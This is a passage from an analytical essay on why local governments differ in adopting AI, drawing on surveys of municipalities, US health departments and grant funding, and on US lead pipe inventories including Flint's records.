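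Of the 853 Japanese local governments with guidelines on generative AI, 654 let staff enter information from the least confidential class, but only 59 allowed a higher class that can include residents' details, and 49 allowed the next one up. The rest may have good case records, but their staff aren't allowed to enter them into a model.

Small places sometimes manage more ambitious uses of AI. Tamamura, a Japanese town of about 36,000, uses it to dispatch shared taxis. The town cut annual running time by more than 1,500 hours while satisfaction with the service rose from 7.9% to 72%. The ministry picked this example to show what is possible, so it may not be typical. A dispatch system presumably depends mostly on current bookings, which a town can start collecting without a good archive.

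### What officials say holds them back

Officials surveyed about barriers to AI mostly name a lack of knowledge, trained staff and money. In ICMA's 2024 survey, 77% picked a lack of awareness or understanding of AI, ahead of a shortage of trained personnel. In the Pennsylvania survey, half named a lack of staff expertise and 38% named budgets. ICMA's *AI at the Local Level* reports a survey of 54 municipal officials by Tyler Technologies, which sells software to governments and sponsored the article.

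Another English survey, the Local Government Association's *Local government data capacity and capability*, covered data rather than AI. Between October and December 2024, 96 of 325 councils and combined authorities (30%) replied. Of these, 73% said money held back their use of data, and 71% said legacy systems did.

| Survey | Staff or skills | Money | Law | Records or old systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
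| US local government managers, 2024 (ICMA) | 53% | 40% | 22% | not on the list |
| US municipal officials (Tyler Technologies) | 63% | 41% | 52%, including ethical doubts | 35% (legacy systems) |
| Swiss municipalities, 2025 | 17 of 21, for staff and budget together | see left | 18 of 21 | 8 of 21 (legacy systems) |
| English councils, AI survey | 56% | 62% | 34% (unclear standards or regulation) | 38% (data infrastructure) |
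| English councils, data survey | 67% | 73% | not on the list | 71% (legacy systems) |
| Japanese local governments, AI other than generative | 46% | 36% | 9% (privacy limits) | not among the ten most common answers |

In every survey that asked about both, more respondents named a lack of money than problems with records. The same was true of a lack of staff, except in the English data survey, where more respondents named legacy systems (71%) than a lack of staff (67%). These counts can't rank causes, so they don't show that records matter less.

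ICMA's survey gave respondents a list of seven barriers to choose from, and none mentioned data or records. The result therefore doesn't show how many managers have poor records.

Survey results also depend heavily on how the questions are worded and who answers them. The Local Government Association ran its two surveys within months of each other. When it asked heads of IT for the five biggest barriers to AI, "lack of data infrastructure" came fifth, at 38%. When it asked heads of data to tick everything that held back their use of data, legacy systems came second, at 71%. The ranking also changed with the question within the AI survey. When councils were asked how ready they were for AI, 69% said their data was not ready, which made data the second biggest problem by that measure, just behind the workforce at 74%.

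The association notes that councils focused on recent AI, especially generative AI, when they answered. If officials are thinking of a chatbot that drafts emails, they have little reason to name records as a barrier. In Japan, the leading concern about generative AI was inaccurate output, followed by a shortage of staff and the risk of leaking confidential information. These tallies therefore mostly reflect views on assistants, and are weaker evidence about predictive tools or automated matching, where records should matter most according to the theory.

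A government also has to know that its records are poor before it can report the problem. In the data survey, 75% of respondents said poor data quality was a great or moderate challenge. Counties and single-tier councils, which tend to be larger, were significantly more likely to say so than district councils, which share their area with a county. In Switzerland, 9 of 13 cantonal administrations named legacy systems, compared with 8 of 21 municipalities.

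Larger councils may actually have messier systems, since they run more services, but they also have more staff whose job is to notice problems. The median district had 3 data posts, compared with 24 in counties and single-tier councils. It's hard to say which explanation matters more, but the second would mean that the places with the worst records underreport their problems.

The categories also overlap. *Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2025) places legal barriers to data sharing under data collaboration, and costs and skills in separate categories. If a county cannot get wage records from the state because it has no lawyer to draft an agreement, one official might tick "law", another "staff" and a third "data", and all would be right. In *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026), 17 people interviewed about services for children with special needs in the UK likewise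 complained of both an unprepared workforce and a lack of standard definitions.

Finally, a common barrier may be a minor one. Suppose 80 of 100 towns tick "legal uncertainty" and 30 tick "records". If legal doubts delay most of the 80 by a few months, while problems with records stop the 30 from starting at all, the less common barrier does more damage. Counting ticks doesn't measure how much AI use would rise if one barrier went away, which is what we want to know.

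### Size as a confounder

Population is the obvious *confounder* here, meaning a third factor that affects both of the things being compared and so can make them look causally connected when they aren't. Larger places have more staff and bigger budgets, and probably better records, since records cost money. They also handle more cases, which gives a model more to learn from and makes it more worthwhile to build. Wisconsin's gap between 7,403 and 2,279 residents would look the same whether staff or records caused it.

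To separate these factors, researchers would have to compare places of similar size or use a *regression*, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding the others constant. In *Understanding the Determinants of Digital Innovation in California Local Governments*, Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran regressions on a 2023 survey of California cities. Cities with wealthier, more educated communities and those with an independent IT department tended to use more AI and other digital technology. This supports the view that staff and money matter. But an IT department also tends to look after a city's records, and the researchers did not set out to test the effect of records separately.

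*Mapping Territorial Disparities in Artificial Intelligence Adoption Across Local Public Administrations* (Clim, Man and Oncioiu, 2025) covers 347 German local administrations. The researchers made up four typical administrations and used their model to calculate how likely each was to adopt AI. The simulated chance was 72% for an "innovative" western administration and 20% for a "peripheral" rural one.

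The profiles also fit the sample badly. In the innovative profile, at least 10% of staff work in IT, but the highest share in the sample is 7%. In the two weakest profiles, at most 20% of people have higher education, but the lowest share in the sample is 25%.

According to the paper, the index of AI adoption and the regressions use observed data for 2022, with missing values imputed. The index is a poor measure of AI adoption. Two of its five components are the share of services that are fully digitized and IT spending per resident, and each counts double, so a municipality could score well with no AI. Using the index to test whether digitization leads to AI would also be circular. The main regressions avoid this problem because their outcome is only whether an administration had any AI, which 36% did.

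The researchers single out IT staff as the strongest influence, because one extra percentage point of IT staff goes with a 5.6-point higher chance of using AI. But a percentage point is a big step for IT staff, whose share varies little, and a tiny one for urbanization. A fairer comparison multiplies each effect by its standard deviation, a measure of how much places typically differ:

| Factor | Effect on the chance of using AI | Standard deviation | Effect of a typical difference |
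| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urban share of population | 1.7 points per percentage point | 18.2 percentage points | 31 points |
| Share with higher education | 2.1 points per percentage point | 10.7 percentage points | 22 points |
| Average income | 3.4 points per €1,000 | €3,800 | 13 points |
| Regional digital score | 1.2 points per point | 7.9 points | 9 points |
| Share of staff in IT | 5.6 points per percentage point | 1.4 percentage points | 8 points |
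| Population (logarithm) | 0.9 points per unit, not significant | 0.83 | 1 point |

By this rough calculation, IT staff drop from first to fifth. The urbanization effect is too large to believe, since moving from the least to the most urban place in the sample would raise the chance of using AI by more than 100 percentage points. So I would not rely on any single number here.

The most interesting result, in the last row, is that population makes no clear difference once the other factors are held constant. We'd expect this if population is mostly a proxy for wealth, education and staff. The model doesn't include the condition of the records, so we can't tell from it whether that matters too.

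### Looking at the records themselves

Simperl, Majithia and colleagues (2025) looked at records more directly in *Insights from UK councils on standards, readiness and reform*, a report from the Open Data Institute, a UK nonprofit, and the technology company Nortal. The report covers ten council cases. According to the Open Data Institute's page for the report, the researchers used interviews and desk research to compare each council with a framework for "AI-ready" data.

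*Local government data is not AI-ready by default, new report warns* (Horton, 2025) summarizes the findings of a report on local government data. Search tools need standard identifiers and clear descriptions of each dataset. Machine learning needs datasets that others can reproduce, with a documented history and known biases. Generative AI needs text with plenty of context and a way for the model to retrieve it. Dorset's structured social care data suited prediction, but most councils had inconsistent identifiers, missing descriptions and limited ways for programs to access their data.

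Horton reports that the councils making progress all treated data standards as a strategic asset. That might mean that good records lead to useful AI, or that well-run councils are good at both, and ten selected cases can't show which. Nortal also has a commercial interest. Its report *The state of AI-ready data in local government*, filed under its digital transformation services, says that councils that modernize their data "will modernise their services fastest". Elena Simperl, the institute's research director, is more measured, saying that "Councils don't need perfect data to make progress".

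In a larger study, researchers at Heriot-Watt University and the firm GoLLM examined 208 UK councils over 18 months (Eichler, 2026, *Report finds uneven AI readiness across councils*). Some councils were building strong data foundations and deploying targeted tools, while many were only starting to go digital. Scottish councils benefited from coordinated national programs. If these programs supply both staff and shared systems, as regional services elsewhere try to do, their success wouldn't show which of the two a council had been missing.

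The Local Government Association may already hold the data for a better test. In its data survey, the association asked each organization how many data staff it had, how much of a challenge poor data quality was, and how far it had got with AI. The published results cover each question separately, with some comparisons between types of council. The association could compare district councils with similar numbers of data staff and check whether those with better data used more AI. But only 39 districts replied, and 70% of all respondents said they were at the beginning of their work with AI, so the comparison could probably detect only a very large effect.

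## Surveys of local health departments and the grants meant to modernize them

Local health departments in the US are a good place to look for a link between records and AI. Surveys of these departments have covered both data and AI, while surveys of towns and councils have mostly covered the two separately. The federal government has also spent years paying for better data systems in public health. Cities, counties, tribes and districts run more than 3,300 of these departments.

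### What health departments do with data

When a child in a small county may have measles, a clinic sends the health department a case report, a laboratory sends the test result, and vaccination records show which classmates are unprotected. Staff have to match these records to the right people and call the families before the disease spreads. A program that looks for outbreaks needs the same records in a format that lets it compare them.

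Much of this work is still done with phone calls and spreadsheets. Joe Martin, a data engineer on assignment to the Los Angeles County health department, says in Route Fifty's *Los Angeles County works to modernize its public health data infrastructure* that many systems work only because people track down information and remove duplicates by hand. The county has a custom system that lets its epidemiologists search lab reports. It is moving that system to a common standard for health data, so that reports arrive in one format and can go on to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

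Smaller departments often start with less modern data systems. In June 2024, 56 of 83 local departments in Wisconsin answered a state survey. According to the Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *Statewide Public Health Data Infrastructure Assessment*, 79% described outdated technology, 79% described too many poorly connected systems, and 62% still kept some data on paper. These figures come from free-text answers, so they leave out any department that had a problem but didn't mention it.

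The National Association of County and City Health Officials (NACCHO), which represents local health departments, surveyed departments across the country for its *2023 Immunization Profile Study*. Of the 422 departments that responded (41%), more than half used paper to manage immunization records and vaccine stock (NACCHO, 2024).

Yet Goodin, Quinn and colleagues (2026) report in *Trend Analysis and Clustering of Public Health Informatics Practice* that by 2022 about 92% of departments had implemented an immunization registry, a database of who has had which vaccines. Many departments must therefore have had both a registry and paper records. A survey that counts systems doesn't measure how complete their records are.

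### The gap between large and small departments

In JPHMP Direct's *Achieving Equitable Data Modernization* (2025), Indiana public health researchers Umesh Ghimire and Brian Dixon summarize their journal commentary and compare large departments (serving more than 500,000 people) with small ones (serving fewer than 50,000). The AI figures in the table come from NACCHO's *2024 Public Health Informatics Profile Highlights Need for Increased Investments* (2024).

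| Measure | Larger or urban departments | Smaller or rural departments | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working on data modernization | 94% of large | 44% of small | Ghimire and Dixon |
| Working on data modernization | 68% of urban | 44% of rural | Ghimire and Dixon |
| Employ information systems specialists | 78% of urban | 34% of rural | Ghimire and Dixon |
| Use AI, or plan to within a year | 24% of large | 5% of small | NACCHO |

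NACCHO invited a random sample of 1,200 local health departments to take a survey in January and February 2024, and 43%, or about 516, replied. Among medium-sized departments, 7% were using AI or planning to, close to the share of small ones. Some plans never happen, and only 5% of all departments were already using AI, or about 26 of those that replied.

These surveys are unusually useful because local health departments do broadly similar work. Villages and large cities run very different services, but their health departments all track infections and give vaccines. NACCHO also asked about data projects and AI in the same questionnaire.

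Ghimire and Dixon's figures probably come from a different survey, though their summary doesn't name it. NACCHO's *2023 Forces of Change Survey Instrument* (2023) has a section on data modernization, so that survey is a likely source. If so, the 94% and the 24% describe different sets of departments and can't show whether the departments with data projects were the ones using AI. NACCHO could check this in its 2024 responses, but 26 AI users are too few to divide by both size and data project.

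It is also unclear what having a modernization project indicates about a department's records, since a department may have several projects because its records are terrible or none because they are already excellent. The 94% figure measures effort, and some of that effort may be going into systems that are worse than those of a small department with little to connect.

The surveys also don't measure any effect on residents. Ghimire and Dixon write that departments with advanced systems could quickly target help to the worst-affected groups during COVID-19, while others were slow to respond or couldn't. They give no figures for this in the summary, and the faster departments probably also had more staff.

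The early AI gap probably had little to do with records. NACCHO found that local health departments most often used AI to generate communication materials or plans, which doesn't require case reports. A shortage of staff with time to try new tools seems a more likely reason for the lag, at least for this kind of use.

### Two years later

The 2024 figures on AI are now badly out of date. In February 2026, 54 of Ohio's 111 local health districts answered a survey by a state task force. *AI Adoption in Ohio's Local Health Districts* (Schott and Warner, 2026) reports that 83% of them knew of AI use in their district. Some of the increase from 5% must come from the difference in questions, since one employee using a chatbot counts as "known use". Ohio may also be unusual, and districts interested in AI were probably more likely to reply. But these differences are unlikely to explain most of such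 a large increase.

Ohio's smaller districts were still the least likely to have adopted AI. About 35% of all districts that replied had received formal AI training, compared with 25% of those serving 50,000 people or fewer. Most districts that use AI rely on free tools.

The survey also found that 93% of districts do not permit AI tools to be used with sensitive or protected data, so almost none of this AI is supposed to be used on case reports or vaccination histories. The Ohio results support the view that newer AI reaches places with poor records, but only for work that doesn't involve those records.

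State health agencies, which usually have more data and staff than local departments, show a similar pattern. *The State of AI in Public Health* (2026), from the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials (ASTHO), gives early results from 41 state and territorial agencies. About 30% used AI for administration, and the same share used it to write reports and other content. Only six agencies (14%) used it to detect anomalies, monitor disease or make predictions. About a third used no AI.

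The agencies most often complained of a lack of guidance on using AI in public health (64%), followed by a lack of skills (55%). Only 20% named technical problems such as connecting systems. As with the towns in the last section, officials who are thinking mainly of drafting tools may not notice how much their records matter.

### Staff, shared systems and counties without a department

More than 60% of local health departments had no staff dedicated to *informatics*, the work of organizing health data and making it usable, according to NACCHO. In Missouri, a public health official quoted by the public radio station KBIA (2025) said that large departments may have several epidemiologists, while small rural ones often rely on people with no background in data analysis.

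Staffing and records are hard to separate because the people who maintain the records are often the ones who would have to run the AI. Goodin and colleagues grouped departments by how many data systems they used in 2022. The departments with the fewest systems differed significantly from the others on five of seven IT tasks. How a department was governed made no significant difference.

Another analysis of the same NACCHO survey, *Organizational Characteristics Associated with Health Information*, suggests the opposite about governance. Among 441 departments, those under shared state and local control had higher odds of receiving lab reports electronically. The two analyses used different methods and outcomes, so they don't necessarily conflict, but it's hard to tell from them whether state control helps, as Ghimire and Dixon suggest it might.

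The same study found that departments with larger workforces made more use of electronic case reporting, health records and immunization registries. Yet departments serving small populations had higher odds of having a registry than those serving medium-sized ones. States usually build and maintain these registries, so a small department may need little more than a login.

Shared systems have drawbacks too. *Assessing Public Health Capacity for Infectious Disease Modeling*, an interview study, finds that small and rural departments lack the computing power to host their own data, so they depend on data the state holds. Local staff mostly manage individual cases while states mostly watch for trends, so local departments can end up with models that don't suit their priorities. Better records would not give the smallest departments time to use a disease model, since some have the equivalent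 of half a nurse, according to one state official.

Some places have no local health department to survey. *Assessing the public health informatics workforce in Texas local health departments* (Leos, Hammarberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that more than 180 Texas counties rely on the state for all public health services. Surveys of local departments therefore miss some of the places with the least local capacity. Large departments can lack specialists too. Of the 11 Texas departments in the study, ten of them large, only three had an informatics unit or a chief informatics officer in 2022.

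### The argument that grants widen the gap

Ghimire and Dixon argue that federal grants keep the gap open. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. The federal government often awards money for data systems through competitions.
2. Departments that already have grant writers and working IT systems submit stronger applications and win.
3. They use the money to hire specialists and improve their systems.
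4. They enter the next competition with an even stronger application, while the other departments fall further behind.

Funding here depends on a department's ability to apply for it, which differs from the theory that funding depends on recorded need. A department could document its needs perfectly and still not be funded.

The best evidence on how funding reaches local health departments comes from *Local Health Department Funding Experiences* (Orr, Stabler and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with staff at nine departments (two small, five medium and two large). Many had no dedicated grant writer, and some perceived a bias among funders toward large departments. The report's first recommendation to local departments is to hire experienced grant writers and get a grant management system. A department that is short of money because it can't win grants would struggle to afford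 either.

Most federal money goes to state health departments, which decide how much to pass on to local ones. Some states use formulas that give each jurisdiction an equal base amount and divide the rest by population. These formulas give small counties more per resident than large ones, which is the opposite of what the cycle predicts. States can also keep the money. One interviewee said that their state had kept an overdose prevention grant and that this reduced services across the state.

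Eligibility rules also favor large departments, regardless of how good their applications are. Direct CDC awards to the nine departments were rare and went mostly to the larger ones. Some of the others wanted direct awards but didn't qualify. The largest recent program, the Public Health Infrastructure Grant, went to 107 health departments, including 48 large localities, according to *Connecting Public Health, Technology, and Communities* by NNPHI, a network of public health institutes. The rest were mainly states and territories, so a small rural department could get a share only through its state.

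Orr and colleagues acknowledge that the nine departments are not a representative sample. NACCHO also commissioned the study and contributed to the report, which finds that departments prefer to receive federal money through NACCHO rather than through their states. That finding may be accurate, but NACCHO stands to benefit from it. Its interest is less likely to have affected the more basic facts about who receives federal awards.

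Even departments that win grants may not keep what they gain. Martin says that Los Angeles County lost an epidemiologist from its data project when the money for her job ran out, which probably delayed the project by months. NACCHO (2025) finds that nearly 40% of large departments lost jobs in 2023, compared with 19% of all departments, possibly because temporary pandemic posts ended. Large departments have more jobs to lose, so that comparison exaggerates how badly they did. An earlier NACCHO survey found that large departments were less likely to face budget cuts in 2023, at 7% compared with 14% of small departments and 21% of medium ones.

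*Data Modernization Initiative*, which the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists (CSTE) wrote after a meeting of health officials in March 2023, describes a similar pattern of "boom-and-bust" funding. Participants said that funding rises in an emergency and falls soon afterward. They wanted a minimum level of data capacity for every department, and they gave priority to upgrading a disease-tracking system that many poorer jurisdictions use. But 78% of the participants from outside the federal government worked for states, and the report's main text doesn't discuss who wins competitive grants.

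Ghimire and Dixon also report that larger departments were more successful at getting extra modernization money between 2020 and 2023. The cycle could explain this, but population-based eligibility could explain it equally well. NACCHO found that most departments were working on modernization in early 2024 although only a quarter had received extra funding for it, which means many departments start data projects without such funding.

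Whether winning one grant helps a health department win later ones remains untested. A test would need to follow the same departments through several rounds of grants and compare those that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost. Lists of awards aren't enough because they omit departments that lost or never applied. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that large departments have better access to federal money, partly because of their staff and partly because of the rules.

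### What the federal money can buy

The CDC's data modernization program has had its own line in the federal budget since fiscal year 2020. Among other things, it pays for software that helps local officials use incoming reports, for upgrades to the disease-tracking system that CSTE's participants wanted to improve, and for a single agreement to replace the many that now govern data sharing with the CDC.

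The infrastructure grant is much larger, but little of it was for data. According to *CDC announces $4 billion in funding for public health workforce*, from the National Association of Counties (NACo), the CDC's original announcement set aside $3 billion over five years for staff, $700 million for basic capabilities and $200 million, or about 5% of the total, for data modernization. States had to pass on 40% of the workforce money to local departments. If staff are the main limit, spending most of the grant on them makes sense, and a department could use the money to hire the specialist it lacks.

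Advocates say the total is far too small. A letter to Congress published by the laboratory medicine association ADLM estimates that modernizing state, tribal, local and territorial systems would cost $7.8 billion over five years. Congress had provided about $1 billion when the letter was written. The signatories were asking for money, so their estimate may be high, but exaggeration alone probably doesn't explain a gap this large.

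Some of the money can pay for AI. Network for Public Health Law's *AI in Public Health Data Modernization* (2026) lists the Implementation Center Program, funded by the infrastructure grant, as one of two main routes. One of the program's three priorities covers emerging technologies such as AI, and projects have to fit a set of topics that includes cancer reporting and maternal health. Departments may be able to join the program's second wave.

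The other is the Rural Health Transformation Program, which funds plans that states propose. Texas's plan included an AI and telehealth initiative to reduce paperwork and identify the patients at greatest risk. Alaska proposed training health care providers to use AI and increasing the number of hospitals and clinics that do. Both plans focus mainly on patient care, so rural health departments may get little of the money unless their states choose to include them.

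The CDC also published an AI strategy in 2026 and guidance on generative AI for health departments. The Network for Public Health Law expects the best-resourced departments to be best able to use such materials. If so, even free help could widen the gap between departments. Ohio has tried to avoid this with statewide staff training, which more than 450 people attended. It is also developing a pilot that would give every local district access to paid AI tools.

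### Whether the gap has narrowed

No published evaluation appears to compare small and large departments before and after the federal money arrived. The CDC instead reports national progress, with more than 60,000 facilities now sending electronic case reports and 69% of death records in its provisional data arriving within ten days, up from 10% in 2010. These figures show that data move faster, but they aren't broken down by department size, and a report that reaches the CDC quickly may do little for a county with no staff to read it.

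*Best Practices for Data Modernization Across the United States Public Health System*, a 2025 review, comes closest to evaluating the projects themselves. It finds promising work on shared standards and real-time disease monitoring, but describes the efforts as limited in scale and inconsistently implemented.

Goodin and colleagues find that the share of local health departments with electronic health records rose from 19% in 2010 to 61% in 2022, and that other data systems spread too, though some departments adopted them more slowly than others. The trend can't be credited to the modernization program, because most of this period came before the dedicated funding and the pandemic brought both money and urgency after 2020.

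Hospitals provide a longer test of modernization funding because a 2009 law paid them to adopt electronic records. *The digital divide in adoption and advanced use of electronic health records*, a study of US hospitals from 2008 to 2023, finds that the gap between rural and urban hospitals in adopting comprehensive electronic records peaked at more than 25 percentage points in 2016. By 2023 nearly all hospitals had certified electronic records, but rural hospitals still lagged in exchanging data with other organizations and reporting to public health agencies.

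The study can't show how much of this the payments caused. But if health departments follow the same path, small ones will eventually get the basic systems and still lack the links needed to detect outbreaks. Rural departments may also face a problem their own grants can't fix, because some of their case reports have to come from those hospitals.

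## A national inventory and a case study: lead water pipes

Surveys mostly record what officials think of their data, but the United States has something closer to a measurement of the gaps in its water pipe records, because federal rules require water systems to list their pipes and report how many they can't identify. In Flint, Michigan, researchers also used AI to predict which homes had lead pipes, and crews then dug up thousands of pipes, which showed where the predictions were right. Few other uses of AI in public services have been checked so directly.

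### The duty to list every pipe

A *service line* is the pipe that carries water from the main under the street into a building. Many older ones contain lead. When these corrode, lead gets into the water, and even low levels can cause learning and behavior problems in children. The utility often owns the part nearest the main, and the property owner owns the rest.

A federal regulation gave water systems until October 16, 2024 to make a first list of their service lines. It covers systems that serve residents all year and places such as schools and factories that have their own supply. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a public dashboard, *Service Line Inventory*, that sorts the lines into lead, non-lead, unknown, and "galvanized requiring replacement". Galvanized pipes are zinc-coated iron or steel pipes that can pick up lead from a pipe upstream. Each system reports to its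 state, which sends the totals to EPA, according to the slides for LSLR Collaborative's *EPA's Service Line Inventory Dashboard* (2026).

Gaps in the list become more expensive over time. Under EPA's guidance note *LCRI Service Line Inventories* (2026), systems must file a fuller list by November 1, 2027, and most have until the end of 2037 to identify every unknown line. Liu (2026) reports in *Fewer lead water pipes remain around Wisconsin, but thousands remain unknown* that after the 2027 deadline, regulators will treat unknown lines as lead and systems will have to replace at least 10% of their lead lines each year.

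Many water systems can't complete their inventories because nobody kept the records. The best evidence is a "tap card", which describes a pipe and its installation, but Wisconsin communities had no duty to preserve these cards and many didn't. Digging up a pipe to check it costs thousands of dollars, and utilities need the owner's permission to look at the private part of the line.

The records that survive are often wrong. Greiling and Robinson, in *Lead-Free Water Challenge*, describe a pilot with six municipalities and their work elsewhere. They found rooms full of index cards, cards damaged by water, and handwriting in which an "L" for lead looked like a "C" for copper. One inspector had consistently used "lead" to mean "pipe". Sometimes as many as half the records they tested were inaccurate. Both work for BlueConduit, which sells predictions to utilities with poor records, so they have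 a reason to stress the problem, but the results from Flint support their account.

A utility may know what a line is made of even when the inventory lists it as "unknown." Officials in Lancaster, Wisconsin, began looking for lead pipes in the 1990s and found two, plus about 50 lines they couldn't identify. The state still marked more than 1,700 of the city's 1,845 lines as unknown because the utility had not saved its old inspection records and couldn't document its findings.

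### What the lists contain

The first national figures came out in November 2025. *What Best Available Data Tells Us About Lead Service Lines*, an analysis by Sevillano and Galante-Johnson for the Environmental Policy Innovation Center, used the data as of December 1, 2025, which covered 56,982 water systems.

| Reported material | Service lines | Share of reported lines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-lead | 72,976,947 | 73% |
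| Unknown | 23,521,065 | 24% |
| Lead | 1,973,932 | 2% |
| Galvanized requiring replacement | 969,771 | 1% |

The 24% could be too high or too low. States don't have to report non-lead lines until November 2027, and adding the missing ones would lower the share. But systems that have reported nothing don't appear in the table, and their records may be worse than average.

The gaps vary widely among water systems and states. About 65% of systems reported that all their lines were non-lead, while 3,060 systems (5%) reported every line as unknown. Oregon, Alaska, California, Colorado and Washington have identified more than 90% of their reported lines, while New Mexico and Pennsylvania have identified fewer than half. In about a third of states, more than 30% of lines are unknown.

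Small systems don't have clearly worse records than large ones. *Drawing the Line* (Scott, Rabinow and Clark, 2025), a study of New York State, finds that around 70% of systems serving fewer than 10,000 people have identified every line, compared with only 21 of the 116 systems serving 10,000 to 50,000 people and none of the 31 larger ones. More than 95% of lines are unknown in Niagara Falls and Schenectady.

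This comparison favors small systems because some have only a few lines to check, such as a church's system with five. If we count lines instead of systems, the 31 large systems have identified about 77% of theirs, and all the others together about 71%. Without New York City and Suffolk County, though, the figure for large systems drops to about 65%, so size alone doesn't seem to explain much.

Inventories also vary widely among Wisconsin's municipal water systems. As of April 2026, 312 of 610 had identified every line, while 102 reported more than half of their lines as unknown. Whether earlier staff kept the record cards may matter as much as a town's size or budget. One manager who moved from Mount Horeb to Whitewater found the job much easier in Whitewater, which had comprehensive records for each line.

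It is harder to tell whether poorer places have worse records, because EPA's dashboard breaks the counts down by state, type of system and population served, but not by income. Greiling and Robinson say that lead pipes tend to concentrate in neighborhoods with older housing, lower incomes and more racial diversity. If those neighborhoods also have worse records, the gaps would fall where the danger is greatest, but the national data can't confirm that their records are worse.

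A state audit found that 951 of New York's 2,951 water systems missed the 2024 deadline, according to Route Fifty's *Data will be key to lead pipe removal efforts, nonprofit says* (2026). Scott and colleagues counted 243 systems with no inventory on the state's website in July 2025. People they interviewed suspected that some of these systems had entered the wrong ID number or filed several water districts as one. Several understood that the state health department had just one person working on the inventories. At least part of the gap therefore reflects a shortage of staff rather than a lack of records.

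### Money follows the lists

The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 provided $15 billion over five years to replace lead service lines, and EPA divides the money among the states. At first it used a survey of a sample of water systems. Since fiscal year 2025 it has used the inventories. EPA's *2025 Update to the 7th Drinking Water Infrastructure Needs Survey and Assessment* (2025) describes the calculation, which works out as follows for each state:

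projected lead lines = L + U × L / (L + N)

L is the number of lines reported as lead or galvanized requiring replacement, N the number of non-lead lines, and U the number of unknown lines. EPA thus assumes that a state's unknown lines contain lead as often as its known ones. A state's share of the national total determines its share of the money, with a minimum of 1%.

When a system reports no data, EPA counts all of its lines as non-lead. It kept this rule for the last round of funding, worth $2.875 billion (Kramer, 2026, *Fiscal Year 2026 Lead Service Line Replacement Allotments*).

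Suppose a state has reported 100,000 lead lines, 900,000 non-lead lines and 400,000 unknown lines, and one city with 100,000 lines has yet to report. If the city lists all its lines as unknown, the state has 500,000 unknown lines. EPA counts 10% of them as lead, the same share as among lines of known material, and projects a total of 150,000 lead lines. If the city reports nothing, EPA counts its lines as non-lead. The lead share then falls to about 9% and the projected total to about 136,000. That total is about 9% lower, partly because the lower share also applies to every other system's unknown lines.

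EPA's national estimate of lead lines fell from 9.2 million, based on the survey, to about 4 million, based on the inventories. Sevillano and Galante-Johnson attribute the drop largely to the adjustments for missing data, including the one for systems that reported nothing, so not all of the drop is evidence of fewer lead pipes.

The main defense of the rule is that it rewards reporting. If EPA assumed that systems that hadn't reported had an average amount of lead, a state could collect money for them without asking anyone to check for it. The survey was also flawed. EPA's Inspector General found risks in the earlier data from Florida and Texas, and EPA says the newer inventories lowered the estimated need in both states. The trade publication ENR reported that an association of Great Lakes cities, where lead pipes are common, supported the switch.

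The objection is that a system may have failed to report because it has no staff or no records, and it may also have lead pipes. The incentive works poorly on such a system because the state receives the money, but the utility has to search the basements. The incentive also does little in states that get the 1% minimum. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *2026 Lead Pipe Funding* counts 31 of these in 2026. A state at the minimum gains no money from better reporting unless it finds enough lead to rise above 1%.

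The formula can also reward a state for leaving lines unidentified. A non-lead line listed as unknown adds a fraction of a lead line to the state's total, but once the utility identifies it, it adds nothing and lowers the ratio. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *Full Lead Service Line Replacement Is Closer Than We Thought* suggests that something like this happened in Texas, which had restricted the use of predictive models, and reports that the state's estimate rose by 119,145 lines. That seems to conflict with EPA's statement that the Texas estimate fell, so the example is weak, but the incentive follows from the formula's arithmetic.

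It's difficult to say how much money the no-data rule has redirected. New York's biggest systems have all filed, so the missing ones are probably small and have little effect on the state's total. The rule matters more in a state like New Mexico, where roughly a third of systems have submitted nothing, but such states may get the minimum funding anyway.

The Environmental Policy Innovation Center expects the federal funds to cover only 15% to 21% of the cost in the most heavily burdened states. But more money wouldn't solve everything either. The New York audit that Route Fifty covered found that most municipalities had left their part of a $30 million state grant from 2018 unspent, partly because the state's guidance on using it was unclear.

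### Flint's paper records

Flint switched its water supply from Detroit's system to the Flint River in April 2014 to save money. Officials failed to treat the new water against corrosion, so the pipes corroded and residents drank water with elevated lead for nearly two years before the problem received proper attention. State and federal governments then directed more than $125 million to replacing service lines. An older federal rule required Flint to keep a list of its lead lines, but the city had failed to do so. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) describes how a team at the University of Michigan helped the city find the pipes.

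Officials eventually found more than 100,000 handwritten index cards in the basement of the water department. *Getting the Lead Out*, an article from the University of Michigan's business school, dates the oldest to 1910. Captricity, a data company, donated the use of AI software that converted the handwriting on the scanned cards into usable data. Students at the university's Flint campus digitized a second source, a set of old maps with handwritten notes on each property's service line.

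The cards are often the best-remembered part of the story, but it is unclear how much they helped. Michigan Ross explains that the researchers built their database from the maps, while the data from the cards went to the city's replacement team. Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020), in *Getting the Lead Out*, also name only the maps as their source of historical records. Flint therefore shows that software could read old cards in 2016, though it is weak evidence that reading them improved the predictions. (A later section covers trials of AI transcription elsewhere.)

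The city's records turned out to be unreliable. Abernethy and colleagues compared them with the pipes that crews or inspectors had seen:

| Material in the city's records | Homes verified | Copper throughout | Share copper throughout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copper | 1,489 | 1,115 | 75% |
| Copper/lead | 1,076 | 109 | 10% |
| Galvanized/other | 2,094 | 113 | 5% |
| Lead | 84 | 24 | 29% |
| Unknown | 2,034 | 152 | 7% |

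A quarter of the homes recorded as "copper" had a different material in the ground. Only 7% of homes recorded as "unknown" had copper throughout, a smaller share than among the few homes recorded as "lead". Across all verified homes whose record named a material, the figure was 29%.

If Flint had assumed that its unknown lines resembled its known ones, as EPA's formula does for each state, it would have missed many hazardous pipes. The data were missing not at random, at least in the looser sense of that term. This doesn't mean EPA's formula gives too low a national total, because in some states, such as Minnesota and Tennessee, many lines that were unknown in the earlier survey are now listed as non-lead.

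The 7% also comes from a skewed sample. The city chose its first homes partly because they had high lead levels in their water or young children, and crews kept going where they expected to find lead. Three years into the program, the city had checked 24,304 homes and replaced pipes at 9,448 of them, or 39%. The share of safe pipes among all homes with "unknown" records was therefore probably much higher than 7%.

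### Choosing where to dig

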